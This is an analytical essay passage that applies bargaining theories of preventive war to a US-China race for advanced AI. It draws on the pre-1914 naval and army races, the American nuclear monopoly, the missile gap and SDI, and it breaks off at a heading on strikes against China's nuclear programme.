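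Fearon illustrates pre-emptive war with two gunslingers. Both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. States are in this position if striking first greatly improves their chance of winning. According to the formula in *War as a Commitment Problem*, if war would destroy a tenth of the stake, peace between patient states breaks down once a side's chance of winning is about 11 percentage points higher when it attacks first than when its rival does.

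Powell argues that first-strike advantages and expected shifts in power create the same underlying problem. A state that decides not to strike gives its rival the chance to strike first, and this is itself a sudden shift in power. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, though they leave less room for a deal when other problems arise. He thinks preventive motives have mattered more, and cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

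*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to a race for superintelligence. It argues that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of war before one state develops it. The essay calls this war "pre-emptive", but what it describes is mostly preventive. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better warning systems and well-protected forces make it less urgent to shoot first, but they do much less to reassure a government that expects to be powerless in five years.

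States can also attack without trying to win a war. Bas and Coe note that a limited strike on a rival's programme would probably be less destructive than full-scale war, but might fail or have to be repeated. If a state could delay a rival's AI programme with little loss to itself, it could therefore be tempted to attack even when the losses from full-scale war would be far too great.

Two further motives for war do not require a shift in power between the countries. *War as a Commitment Problem* shows that a state may fight because staying strong enough to deter its rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. Leaders may also choose a war that is bad for their country if winning it would help them stay in power. An expensive AI race could strengthen the first motive. The second is easy to overlook because these models refer to "China" and "the United States" as if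 each were a single actor, when both are groups of people with their own jobs to protect.

### Hidden programmes and the value of waiting

Some shifts in power come from economic growth, but *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large and rapid ones come from military investments that a government chooses to make. A rival can try to deter these investments. If everyone can see the investment, the threat of a preventive war is enough to stop it, and peace holds. If the investment might go undetected, a state may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

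AI differs from this picture because both countries are known to have large AI programmes, but neither government can be sure how advanced the other's unreleased systems are. Bas and Coe's model fits this situation better. In it, one state already has a new military technology, and each year there is some chance that its rival will get it too. War is worthwhile only if the advantage the first state stands to lose exceeds the combined cost of war to both sides, and if the rival is likely enough to succeed. If the first state's chance of winning would fall from 60% to 20%, war would cost each side 0.1 and δ is 0.95, their condition is met when the rival's chance of success each year is above about 13%.

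The leading state has a reason to put off an attack while its rival's success still looks distant, because war would certainly bring losses and the rival might not succeed. Suppose the rival's yearly chance of success starts at 5% and jumps to 20% after three years. The leading state would hold back for those three years and then attack. But there is a 14% chance that the rival would have succeeded by then. In that case there is no preventive war, and the leading state has lost its advantage because it waited.

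The rival therefore has a strong reason to hide its progress. If the leading state could see everything, it would attack at the last moment, when success was certain and the case for war was strongest. With very little information, it has to spread its guesses about the timing over many years, and no single year may look dangerous enough to justify an attack.

This seems to contradict Debs and Monteiro, for whom openness keeps the peace. The two models differ on whether the rival can stop. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state that expects to be caught can decide not to invest, whereas in Bas and Coe's the technology keeps spreading whatever anyone decides, so better surveillance only helps the attacker choose when to strike. AI development currently looks closer to the second case, because many private companies are pursuing it for profit and neither government has shown that it could halt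 them all. If the two governments could credibly stop or slow development, openness would become much safer.

War can also come before either side has the technology. Suppose that having it alone would raise a state's chance of winning by 0.3, and that the effects would cancel out if both states had it. If each has a 20% chance of developing it next year, the expected shift is zero. If one has a 20% chance and the other 10%, the expected shift is 0.03 in favour of the first. Under the simple condition above, this is just enough to provoke a rival with a 60% chance of winning a war today. It would not provoke one with a 40% chance, whose threshold is about 0.037. Bas and Coe add that the danger grows if each side expects whoever succeeds first to attack, because there is then less to gain by waiting. They suggest that Israel's nuclear programme contributed to the 1967 Six-Day War in this way,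 although they acknowledge that historians dispute this.

Bas and Coe's clearest example is the Musket Wars in New Zealand. In the early nineteenth century, European ships brought muskets to the northern coast, and the Maori tribes that got them first began raiding tribes that had none. The fighting lasted almost thirty years and killed or displaced enormous numbers of people. Bas and Coe interpret the wars as preventive, because the armed tribes knew that traders would soon reach their neighbours. The timing fits this interpretation, but plunder and old feuds could also explain the raids, and their evidence for the preventive motive is mainly circumstantial.

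Governments have little reason to fight over the next new technology when they don't know what it will be, because most new technologies change the military balance only a little. Nuclear weapons were different after 1945, because everyone had seen what they did. AI is between these two cases. Nobody has seen what superintelligence would do to a war, but many officials and company leaders now say it will decide the rivalry. The more firmly governments believe this, the more reason they have to fight over it.

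### Is parity the dangerous point?

An older explanation is *power transition theory*, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed and later developed with Jacek Kugler. It holds that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger approaches parity in power with the dominant state. While the gap is wide, the challenger cannot hope to win and the dominant state has no need to fight. When the gap closes, either might think it could win.

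Parity has no special role in the commitment problem. In the example above, the threshold is about 0.032 for a declining state with an even chance of winning, and only 0.011 for one with a 90% chance. The stronger state is easier to provoke because it already expects most of the benefits, so its rival has little more to offer. In the commitment problem, the declining state attacks and the rising one would prefer to wait, whereas in power transition theory the challenger usually starts the war.

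Private information could partly reconcile them. When two states are almost equally strong, a small error about either side's strength can change which side expects to win. Fearon notes that a state, whether rising or declining, may fight to prove that it is stronger than others think.

The theory is hard to test on the present rivalry because its prediction depends on how the two economies are measured. At purchasing power parity, they have been in or past the theory's danger zone for a decade, but at market exchange rates they have been moving away from it since 2021.

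*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that the theory is well suited to AI. The theory traces national power to a country's population, economy and political capacity, and AI could change how much power a country gets from all three. Researchers usually treat AI more narrowly, as another weapon or industry. The paper's argument is conceptual and does not measure the effect. AI could plausibly make population matter less, for example, which would help China as its workforce shrinks. But because the theory is built around gradual growth, it is less useful for understanding a year in which one country suddenly pulls ahead.

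### Allison's sixteen cases

The Greek historian Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the rise of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison named the danger of power transitions after him and provided the best-known evidence for it. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen rivalries from the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve of them ended in war.

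This is often quoted as if it meant a 75% chance of war between the United States and China. In *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, Hanania criticises the list for unclear definitions, omitted variables and selection bias. Selection bias may be the most serious of these, because a rivalry that ended in a great war is much easier to notice than one that faded away. If the list missed twelve peaceful transitions, the true rate of war would be 12 in 28, or 43%. To tell whether the shifts in power caused the wars, we would also need to know how often great powers fought when no such shift was under way.

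Sixteen cases would be too few to estimate the rate of war precisely even if Allison had drawn them at random, since a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 93%. As Hanania notes, Allison concedes that the data set is small. The cases also go back to the rivalry between Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, when no war could destroy both sides within hours. The American-Soviet rivalry, the closest match to the China-US one because both sides were nuclear-armed superpowers, is one of the four that stayed peaceful.

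Another problem with applying the list to AI is that it sorts rivalries by whether one power was catching up, not by how fast or how predictably it did so. The commitment problem implies that speed and predictability matter most, though what leaders expected at the time would matter too. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* says the project is exploring how real changes in power are reflected in people's perceptions of it. That research would be a more useful guide than the count of wars.

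Some Chinese scholars doubt that the old pattern applies. Cai (2025), in *Beyond the Thucydides Trap*, argues that AI sharpens the rivalry by strengthening armies, economies and states, but also restrains it. The two countries depend on the same supply chains, face some of the same risks from AI, and have researchers who work together. Cai calls the result "symbiotic competition". In the model, these ties mean that both governments would lose more by going to war. But both are working to cut these ties, the United States through export controls and China by building its own chips.

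## The naval and army races before 1914

Allison's list does not separate fast shifts in power from slow ones, but two competitions before the First World War let us examine the difference. At sea, one new British ship upset a rivalry that had been changing gradually. On land, Russia set out to make its army much larger and quicker to mobilise by about 1917, and German generals could work out how many years remained before then. The same four questions apply to both cases: did the technology change the trend, how long did the lead last, did the follower speed up, and did anyone attack because of it?

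### The ship that reset the count

In 1898 and 1900 Germany passed laws to build a battle fleet about two-thirds the size of Britain's. According to the historian Dirk Bönker's entry in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz intended the fleet to be too dangerous for Britain to fight, so that Britain would have to accept Germany as an equal world power. The plan was slow, and it was public because it was set out in law.

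Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in 1906, with ten 12-inch guns and a top speed of 21.6 knots, according to the History Learning Site. Most earlier battleships had four guns of that size and were about three knots slower. Because the new ship made them all look obsolete, it weakened the lead of the Royal Navy, which owned the most of them. Admiral Sir John Fisher, the navy's professional head, had pushed the design through. In a 1907 letter to King Edward VII, Fisher reported that Tirpitz secretly rated the British navy as four times as strong as the German one. But both countries started from zero in ships of the new type, which became known as dreadnoughts. By the end of 1909 Britain had launched eight dreadnought battleships and Germany seven.

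| Year | British launches | German launches | British total | German total | German total as % of British |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1907 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 1909 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| 1910 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| 1911 | 5 | 3 | 16 | 11 | 69% |
| 1912 | 3 | 2 | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| 1913 | 7 | 3 | 26 | 16 | 62% |
| 1914 | 3 | 1 | 29 | 17 | 59% |

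The yearly figures come from the History Learning Site and seem to count each ship in the year it was launched, a year or more before it was ready to fight. They leave out battle cruisers, which were faster and had similar guns but thinner armour.

People at the time disagreed about how much the older ships still mattered. A letter in The Spectator (1908) called it "fatal" to count only dreadnoughts. Another entry in 1914-1918-online emphasises that the new ship also devalued everything Germany had built. Britain wrote off a larger stock of ships, but it had more money to start again. Britain could not have preserved the old standard by holding back, because American and Japanese designers were already working on similar ships.

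At first the Dreadnought stopped Germany from building large warships. Fisher told the king that Germany had been "paralysed" and had begun no battleship or large cruiser for eighteen months. The new ships were too big for many German harbours and for the Kiel Canal, which let the German fleet move between the Baltic and the North Sea. Fisher put the cost of widening and dredging at £12.5 million, and was delighted that deeper channels would also let Britain's older battleships get close to the German coast. He was defending his own ship and may have exaggerated, but the launch figures support his main point. Germany launched nothing comparable until 1908, so Britain's monopoly lasted about two years.

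Germany then sped up its shipbuilding. Its 1906 Navy Bill provided for three large ships a year, and the 1908 bill raised the rate to four a year for the next four years.

### The scare of 1909

In March 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister responsible for the navy, told the House of Commons that the government no longer knew how fast Germany was building (The Spectator, 1909). The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, added that Germany had ordered the next year's four ships early, in autumn 1908, and might already have laid some of them down (Hansard, 1909). A battleship took at least two years to build, so starting a few months early could decide which country was ahead in 1911.

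The forecasts varied widely. McKenna expected 16 British dreadnoughts to 13 German ones in 1911, according to a cable from the United Press Association. The leader of the opposition, Arthur Balfour, thought Britain could have 10 to Germany's 13 as early as December 1910, The Spectator reported. The opening speaker for the opposition's censure motion on 29 March warned of 16 British to 17 German by the end of 1911.

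The two forecasts that put Germany ahead were wrong. By the end of 1910 Germany had launched only eight dreadnought battleships and two battle cruisers, so it could not have had 13 ready for service. Germany did place orders early, but its fleet was not ready ahead of schedule.

The censure debate is also an example of a commitment problem, of the kind Fearon described more than eighty years later. The German government had declared that it would not accelerate its shipbuilding. The opposition speaker accepted that the declaration was sincere, but pointed out that it might be obsolete in a week, whereas a battleship took two years to build. He argued that Britain should therefore plan for what German shipyards could do, whatever Berlin currently intended. The British government had committed itself to four ships that year and asked for the power to order four more. The speaker wanted all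 eight at once. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, replied that better information might soon show that the extra four were unnecessary. In July the government decided to build them anyway.

Britain could do this partly because it had spare capacity. According to the same opposition speech, British plants could make 45,000 tons of armour a year, and the government had ordered only 550 tons in 1907 and 13,915 tons in 1908. The speaker was complaining about neglect, but the idle plants also made it easier to increase production quickly.

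Tirpitz later claimed that Fisher had engineered the scare to get a bigger budget, and Fisher called him a liar. Whoever was right, Britain, the leader, was unsure how fast Germany was building, which led it to overestimate the pace and build more ships itself.

### Why Germany fell behind

Measured by launches, the German dreadnought fleet came closest in size to the British one in 1909, the year of the panic. By 1913 it had fallen below two-thirds of the British fleet, the ratio Tirpitz wanted. Bönker's entry in 1914-1918-online counts 26 German ships to 45 British in 1914, or 58%, including battle cruisers and ships still under construction.

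Money explains most of this. Britain's Liberal government raised new taxes in the "People's Budget" of 1909 and accepted a constitutional crisis to get them. The German government found it increasingly hard to raise revenue, and a growing number of critics inside and outside it argued that Britain was too rich to outbuild and that the army should come first. Germany's building rate of four ships a year ended after 1911. Richard Haldane, the British war minister, visited Berlin in February 1912 to explore a deal, but neither side would accept one that left it worse off. Germany passed another navy law that year, though it was already shifting its spending priorities to the army. Bönker thinks the race was decided almost as soon as it started. German naval leaders still struggled to admit this in 1914, so the government around them in effect gave up the race.

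Tirpitz's fleet also became less useful. In 1912 Britain backed away from the idea of a decisive battle and planned to blockade Germany instead.

The Dreadnought probably did little to change the long-run trend. It made the balance at sea much harder to predict for three or four years, after which shipbuilding capacity and tax revenue mattered again. The disruption was temporary because Britain and Germany could both build the new type of ship. If Germany had been unable to copy it, Britain's two-year monopoly might have become permanent, and German leaders would have had much more to fear.

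### Fisher's talk of striking first

In 1807 British forces attacked Copenhagen and took neutral Denmark's fleet so that France could not use it. A century later, many Germans expected Britain to do the same to them at Kiel, their main Baltic naval base.

Fisher encouraged this fear. In late 1904 he supposedly told Edward VII that the Royal Navy should go to Kiel and take the German ships away. "My God Fisher, you must be mad," the king reportedly answered. The only record of this conversation comes from a journalist who heard the story from Fisher. Lord Selborne, then the navy minister, wrote to the prime minister that Fisher had meant it. But the Admiralty's records contain no sign that it studied such an attack even briefly, and Fisher hardly knew the journalist, so he probably wanted the story to reach Berlin.

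The German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, wrote privately that the Kaiser and responsible military authorities had believed Britain was about to attack. The Kaiser had his army and navy chiefs plan to seize neutral Denmark, to keep the British out of the Baltic if war came. In February 1905 a junior British navy minister said in a speech that the navy would "get its blow in first", before the other side had read that war had been declared. British newspapers took little notice, but the Kaiser summoned the British ambassador. The German ambassador in London had already observed that the British "do not realise that we fear them".

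All this came before the Dreadnought, so the ship did not create the fear, but it did strengthen Fisher's case for an attack. By his own account, he urged the king in 1908 to "Copenhagen" the German fleet while Germany had no dreadnoughts in service and its canal and harbours were not ready for them. His reasoning was openly preventive, since he wanted to deal with a probable enemy before it grew too strong. In his memoirs, published in 1919, Fisher exaggerated how good the opportunity was. He wrote that Britain had seven dreadnoughts ready for battle in May 1907, but in his letter of that year he had counted ships "built and building", and Britain had launched only four dreadnought battleships by the end of 1907.

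Britain had good reasons not to attack the German fleet, though Fisher blamed the lack of a leader like Pitt or Bismarck to order it. Britain could stay ahead by building more ships, so it stood to lose little by waiting. Sinking the German fleet would also have left the German army intact. Friedrich von Holstein, a senior German diplomat, remarked in 1905 that "the English ships have no wheels". Germany could have responded by invading France, and then built another fleet.

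The threats had some value as deterrence. In the Moroccan crisis of 1905–06, the weakness of the German navy was one of the Kaiser's reasons for avoiding war. But the threats also drove him to look for allies against Britain. In 1905 he persuaded the tsar to sign a defensive alliance. It would have damaged Britain badly, but the Russian government soon abandoned it.

### Russia and the year 1917

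Russia's army was in poor condition after losing a war to Japan in 1905, but it then recovered steadily. The largest part of its rearmament, the "Great Programme", won final approval in the summer of 1914 and was to add nearly half a million men to the peacetime army by 1917. French loans were paying for railways to carry troops to Russia's western border more quickly.

None of this required new technology. Railways and conscription were decades old, and the programme sped up a recovery already under way. The programme was dangerous because Germany's war plan relied on defeating France before Russia could attack in force. Each day Russia cut from its mobilisation left Germany one day less to win in the west. A gradual improvement could therefore have a sudden effect, since at some point the plan would stop working.

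Germany also sped up its arming, with a large army law in 1913, but its generals did not expect this to be enough. Engelsberg Ideas' *The Eurasian Century, Part II* quotes Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, as saying in 1912, "I believe a war to be unavoidable", and "the sooner the better". In an account written only later, the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, said Moltke told him in spring 1914 that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still win.

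Three years might be short enough to matter. If Germany's chance of winning had been due to fall from 60% to 50% between 1914 and 1917, it would have fallen by about 3.3 percentage points a year, which is above the previous section's invented threshold of about 2.6. Over ten years, the same fall would have been only one point a year.

### The war council and the canal

On 8 December 1912 the Kaiser met some of his military leaders in Berlin. There was war in the Balkans, and Britain had indicated it might not stay out of a war between Germany and France. Moltke again wanted war soon. Tirpitz asked for a delay of about eighteen months so the navy could finish widening the Kiel Canal. Moltke objected that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would get worse in the meantime.

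The enlarged canal opened in late June 1914, eighteen months after December 1912 and only days before the assassination in Sarajevo that set off the crisis. Shipping Wonders of the World puts the cost of rebuilding it at just over £11 million. The naval race thus shaped the timing of the army race. The navy had a reason to avoid war before the summer of 1914 because the Dreadnought had made the wider canal necessary, while Russia's programme gave the army a reason not to wait until 1917.

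The historian John Röhl gives these dates the most sinister interpretation. According to lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare, he thinks Germany decided on war in November 1912, and that the council met to consider postponing it because Britain had threatened to intervene. The notes also cite the historians Fritz Fischer and Imanuel Geiss, who describe a spike in German newspaper articles warning that Russia would start a war in 1917 unless Germany attacked first.

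The meeting is good evidence that Germany's military leaders thought in terms of windows of opportunity, but much weaker evidence that they had chosen a date for war. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was not there, and Admiral Georg von Müller, who was, wrote in his diary that the result was practically nil. Engineers had been working on the canal for years, so its opening date was not a secret signal for war, and Germany did not arrange the assassination. Müller approached Bethmann about a press campaign on the day of the council, so some of the press articles may show what officials wanted the public to believe.

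### How far do preventive motives explain July 1914?

Engelsberg Ideas gives the strongest version of the preventive argument, that the whole war was a German preventive war. On this view, Germany urged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia, even though this meant war with Russia, because it thought it was losing its chance to dominate the continent.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg agrees that the war was preventive but does not think this makes Germany mainly responsible. According to H-Diplo/ISSF's summary of his argument, Russian and French leaders reasoned similarly. Williamson (2014), in *July 1914 revisited and revised*, sees the view that Germany bore full responsibility as eroding after almost a century.

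The simple model has trouble explaining why several countries would have preventive motives at once. A shift in power that hurts Germany should help Russia and France, so they should have wanted to wait. Yet *Better Now Than Later* (Snyder 2014) starts from the fact that all the continental great powers saw 1914 as a favourable moment for war, and uses it to show the limits of bargaining theory. At least one of those powers must have been wrong about how the balance was shifting.

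A mistaken faith in attack may help explain this. Van Evera (1984) quotes Moltke's principle "that the offensive is the best defense" and finds similar beliefs among other German generals. If attacking were much easier than defending, small changes in strength would matter enormously, and delay would be frightening. Good Authority, a political science site, argues that each continental power would have done better on the defensive. So technology mattered here partly through generals' mistaken beliefs about it.

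Military Strategy Magazine argues that leaders before 1914 feared arms build-ups but also saw them as opportunities to intimidate rivals. German leaders in July 1914 may have hoped to win a diplomatic victory by threatening a war they were also willing to fight.

Germany had a motive for preventive war for years before 1914 without starting one. Its best opportunity was probably in 1905–06, when Russia had just lost to Japan. Some German leaders saw this and wanted to fight, but the Kaiser, Bülow and Tirpitz resisted. Moltke wanted war in 1912 and did not get it. The preventive motive contributed to war only when combined with the assassination of Franz Ferdinand and Austria's quarrel with Serbia.

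German leaders also did not act as if striking first would decide the war. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, governments in the last days of the crisis gave up some of the advantages of a sudden strike to present the war as defensive. Russia's mobilisation on 30 July helped German leaders win over the socialists and other parts of the public. This suggests that fear of how strong Russia would be by 1917 mattered more than fear of a Russian attack that week.

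The evidence suggests that Russia's rearmament made German leaders more willing to risk a great war in 1914 but did not by itself make them start one. Bönker denies that the naval race caused the decision for war, but argues that losing it fed a panic among German elites about their country's future as a world power. He considers this panic a necessary condition for the risks they took in July.

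## The American nuclear monopoly and later Cold War competitions

Germany answered the Dreadnought within two years because its shipyards could build the same kind of ship. After August 1945, the Soviet Union could not build an atomic bomb for several years, however much it spent. This is the closest historical parallel to the fear that one country will develop AI its rival cannot match. During its four-year monopoly, the United States never used the bomb to attack the Soviet Union and gained surprisingly little from it in peacetime.

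### The crash programme

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee under his secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, to build a Soviet bomb. The historian David Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that Stalin saw Hiroshima as an attempt to give the United States the upper hand in the post-war settlement. A small research effort became a crash programme in a country the war had devastated. Soviet scientists tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949, twenty months after the government's target date but several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable.

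Soviet scientists had help from spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory. He passed on a sketch of the American bomb and key information about implosion, the method of squeezing nuclear material with conventional explosives until it detonates. The first Soviet bomb was a near copy of the one the United States dropped on Nagasaki, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*. Holloway believes that stolen secrets saved the Soviet programme months or even years, the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports. But the Soviets also needed plutonium, and the Nuclear Museum dates their first satisfactory production reactor to autumn 1948, less than a year before the test. This suggests that industrial capacity was by then a tighter limit than design knowledge.

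The American arsenal was also small at first. The table combines official American totals from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* with Soviet estimates from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

| Year | US warheads | US explosive power (megatons) | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
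| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.3 | 25 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.8 | 120 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 | 200 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 17,546 | 660 |
| 1959 | 12,298 | 19,055 | 1,060 |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 10,948 | 2,471 |

The American lead in warheads was far larger after the nuclear monopoly ended than during it. In 1961 the United States had almost 20,000 more warheads than the Soviet Union, but a few hundred Soviet bombs were already enough to make war look disastrous. The size of the nuclear gap therefore mattered less than whether the weaker side had enough weapons to have this effect.

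### What the monopoly bought in Berlin

In June 1948 Soviet forces closed the road, rail and canal routes into West Berlin, although only the United States had atomic bombs. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe in July as a signal, but Holloway notes that they were not modified to carry atomic bombs. American and British aircraft kept the city supplied, which led Stalin to lift the blockade in May 1949. The bomb may help explain why Soviet forces did not shoot at the transport planes, though nobody can prove this.

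Stalin expected Washington to use the bomb to extract concessions, and adopted a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness" to avoid looking weak. The Americans had hoped the bomb would make him easier to bargain with at the London conference of September 1945, but found him more stubborn. Holloway judges that the bomb made Soviet leaders more cautious about war and less willing to compromise in disputes short of war. Its clearest benefit to the United States was confidence, which made American leaders readier to promise to defend Western Europe, as they did in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949.

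The military value of the monopoly was also less than it seemed. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The war plan the Joint Chiefs approved that December assumed that Soviet armies would overrun Western Europe. The United States and its allies would try to hold Britain and North Africa, then fight their way back as they had in 1942–45.

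Washington also tried to trade the monopoly away. Its Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international organisation control over uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, cites research concluding that Moscow rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

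### Proposals to attack while the advantage lasted

A government with a temporary monopoly is in the position of the declining state in Fearon's model, and some Americans therefore favoured preventive war. The military historian Gentile writes that the idea became widespread after 1945, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because it offended an American ideal of never striking first.

Proposals for preventive war became more open after the monopoly ended. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the State Department disowned the speech. Days later General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, lost his post after telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg showed that such thinking was surprisingly common inside the government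 between 1949 and 1954, and that officials worried constantly about losing their advantage.

The timing makes sense if the most important shift was still to come. In 1950 the Soviet Union had about five bombs and little ability to deliver them to American cities. NSC 68, a policy paper Truman received that April, warned that the Soviets could launch a surprise nuclear attack on the United States within four or five years. But it rejected preventive war, arguing that an atomic attack would probably not make Moscow surrender, that Soviet forces could still take most of Europe and Asia, and that most Americans would find an unprovoked attack unacceptable.

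The first two arguments matter most in the bargaining model, where even a state in steep decline stays at peace if it would lose nearly as much in a war as it could gain. For this to explain why the United States stayed at peace, American leaders would need to have thought victory barely worth the losses. Their plan, which accepted losing Europe and then reconquering it, suggests that they expected losses on that scale.

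American intelligence also expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. In Bas and Coe's model, that expectation is a reason to delay an attack, so an accurate forecast might have made the 1948 debate more dangerous.

President Eisenhower came closer to the idea of preventive war than Truman did. In September 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state that if the arms race became unbearable, the United States might have to consider whether its duty to future generations was to start the war at the best moment. His administration formally rejected preventive war around the end of 1954.

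The United States responded mainly by building up its military. The policy paper NSC 68 helped to militarise American policy towards the Soviet Union and drastically increase defence spending, according to Teaching American History's *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security (NSC 68)*. Truman resisted the cost until North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. Annual defence spending rose from $13 billion in 1949 to $50 billion in 1953, according to *Nitze, Paul Henry*, an encyclopedia entry on NSC 68's main author.

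The end of the American nuclear monopoly may have helped cause the Korean War, since Stalin refused to support a North Korean attack in September 1949 but agreed four months later. Holloway thinks the communist victory in China influenced Stalin more, because the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for only about three bombs by the end of 1949. The Soviet bomb may have had a greater effect on China's decision to enter the war. Chinese officials who favoured intervention argued that their new ally's bomb would deter the United States from using its own.

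### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of 1949 sped up American work on the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to ignite a much larger explosion. Truman announced the programme in January 1950, and the first full test, on 1 November 1952, yielded 10 megatons. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate design nine months later and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, so the American lead was about three years.

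The number of American nuclear warheads grew less than fivefold from 1953 to 1957, while their combined explosive power grew about 240-fold. If rapid technical change were enough to cause war, war should have been likely in the mid-1950s.

The hydrogen bomb frightened leaders on both sides. Churchill wrote to Eisenhower in March 1954 that four or five of the new bombs could kill several million people in London. At the Geneva summit in 1955, Eisenhower told Soviet leaders that a country using such weapons risked destroying itself. Khrushchev recalled returning home encouraged, because he realised that "our enemies probably feared us as much as we feared them". Holloway argues that by then each leader knew nuclear war was unacceptable and knew that the others knew it too.

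This outcome depended on a fairly quick Soviet response and on the nature of the weapon. Even without a careful estimate of the balance of power, anyone could see that a 10-megaton bomb would destroy a capital city.

### Sputnik and the mistaken missile gap

The Soviet Union seemed to lead the next competition. It tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and in October used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Atlas, the first American intercontinental ballistic missile, flew its full range in November 1958, about fifteen months after the Soviet test.

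American officials feared that the Soviet Union would turn this technical lead into a large missile force. In 1958 American intelligence thought the Soviets could have about 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and Khrushchev encouraged these fears by boasting about mass production. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. But American spy satellites found very few launch sites, and in September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the existing force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably lower. The early Soviet missile was cumbersome and expensive, and Moscow had chosen to wait for better ones.

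The missile gap, like the scare of 1909, shows that a real technical surprise can produce a false forecast of a rival's deployed forces. The leading power again responded by building more than it needed. During the 1960s, the United States deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles in underground silos, along with a fleet of missile submarines, and the Soviet Union then began a large build-up of its own.

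The danger was greatest after Washington had learned the real balance of nuclear forces. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official announced that the United States was far ahead. A year later Khrushchev secretly placed shorter-range missiles in Cuba, within reach of much of the United States. Historians still debate how much he wanted to protect Cuba and how much he wanted a cheap way to offset Soviet inferiority. If the second motive was important, he took a great risk to reduce an American lead that his own bluff about Soviet strength had helped to create.

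The United States had roughly nine warheads for every Soviet one in 1961, but this did not make its leaders willing to fight. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes that no American president facing a real prospect of nuclear war has believed that dominance was achievable or safe. Some historians think that American superiority helped persuade Khrushchev to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, although it had not stopped him from sending them.

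Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares today's AI race with the nuclear race of these years and calls for a new détente based on AI arms control. The comparison fits the mood of 1957 fairly well, but it is less encouraging about how soon agreements might come. The superpowers signed their first treaty limiting nuclear tests only in 1963, after the Cuban crisis.

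### The shield that was never built

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) that followed studied lasers, interceptors and other ways to destroy missiles in flight. If it had worked, it might have given the United States something close to a second monopoly, because it could have struck the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons while being protected from retaliation. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) places Reagan's missile defence within "a continuous search for superiority" in American nuclear policy.

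The United States spent about $30 billion on missile defence over ten years without deploying a system, so it never had a lead to measure. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused the United States of seeking the ability to strike first without facing retaliation. Soviet scientists also studied missile shields, but many of them favoured cheaper countermeasures, such as decoys and additional missiles. Later CIA estimates showed no large increase in Soviet military spending in response.

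SDI did cause diplomatic harm. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating most or all of their nuclear weapons, but the talks failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI research to the laboratory. The next year he dropped that condition for an agreement on medium-range missiles, partly because Soviet scientists had persuaded him that the shield was unlikely to work, and the two countries signed a treaty banning those missiles.

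The years of greatest tension began before SDI could have affected any military plan. In 1983 Soviet leaders also worried about new American missiles in Europe and a NATO exercise that rehearsed nuclear war, so the effect of Reagan's speech is hard to isolate. SDI was unproven, and the Soviet Union could expect decades of warning before it was deployed, so it had little reason to attack. A rival that believed deployment was only months away might have seen more reason to do so.

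### Plans to strike China's nuclear programme

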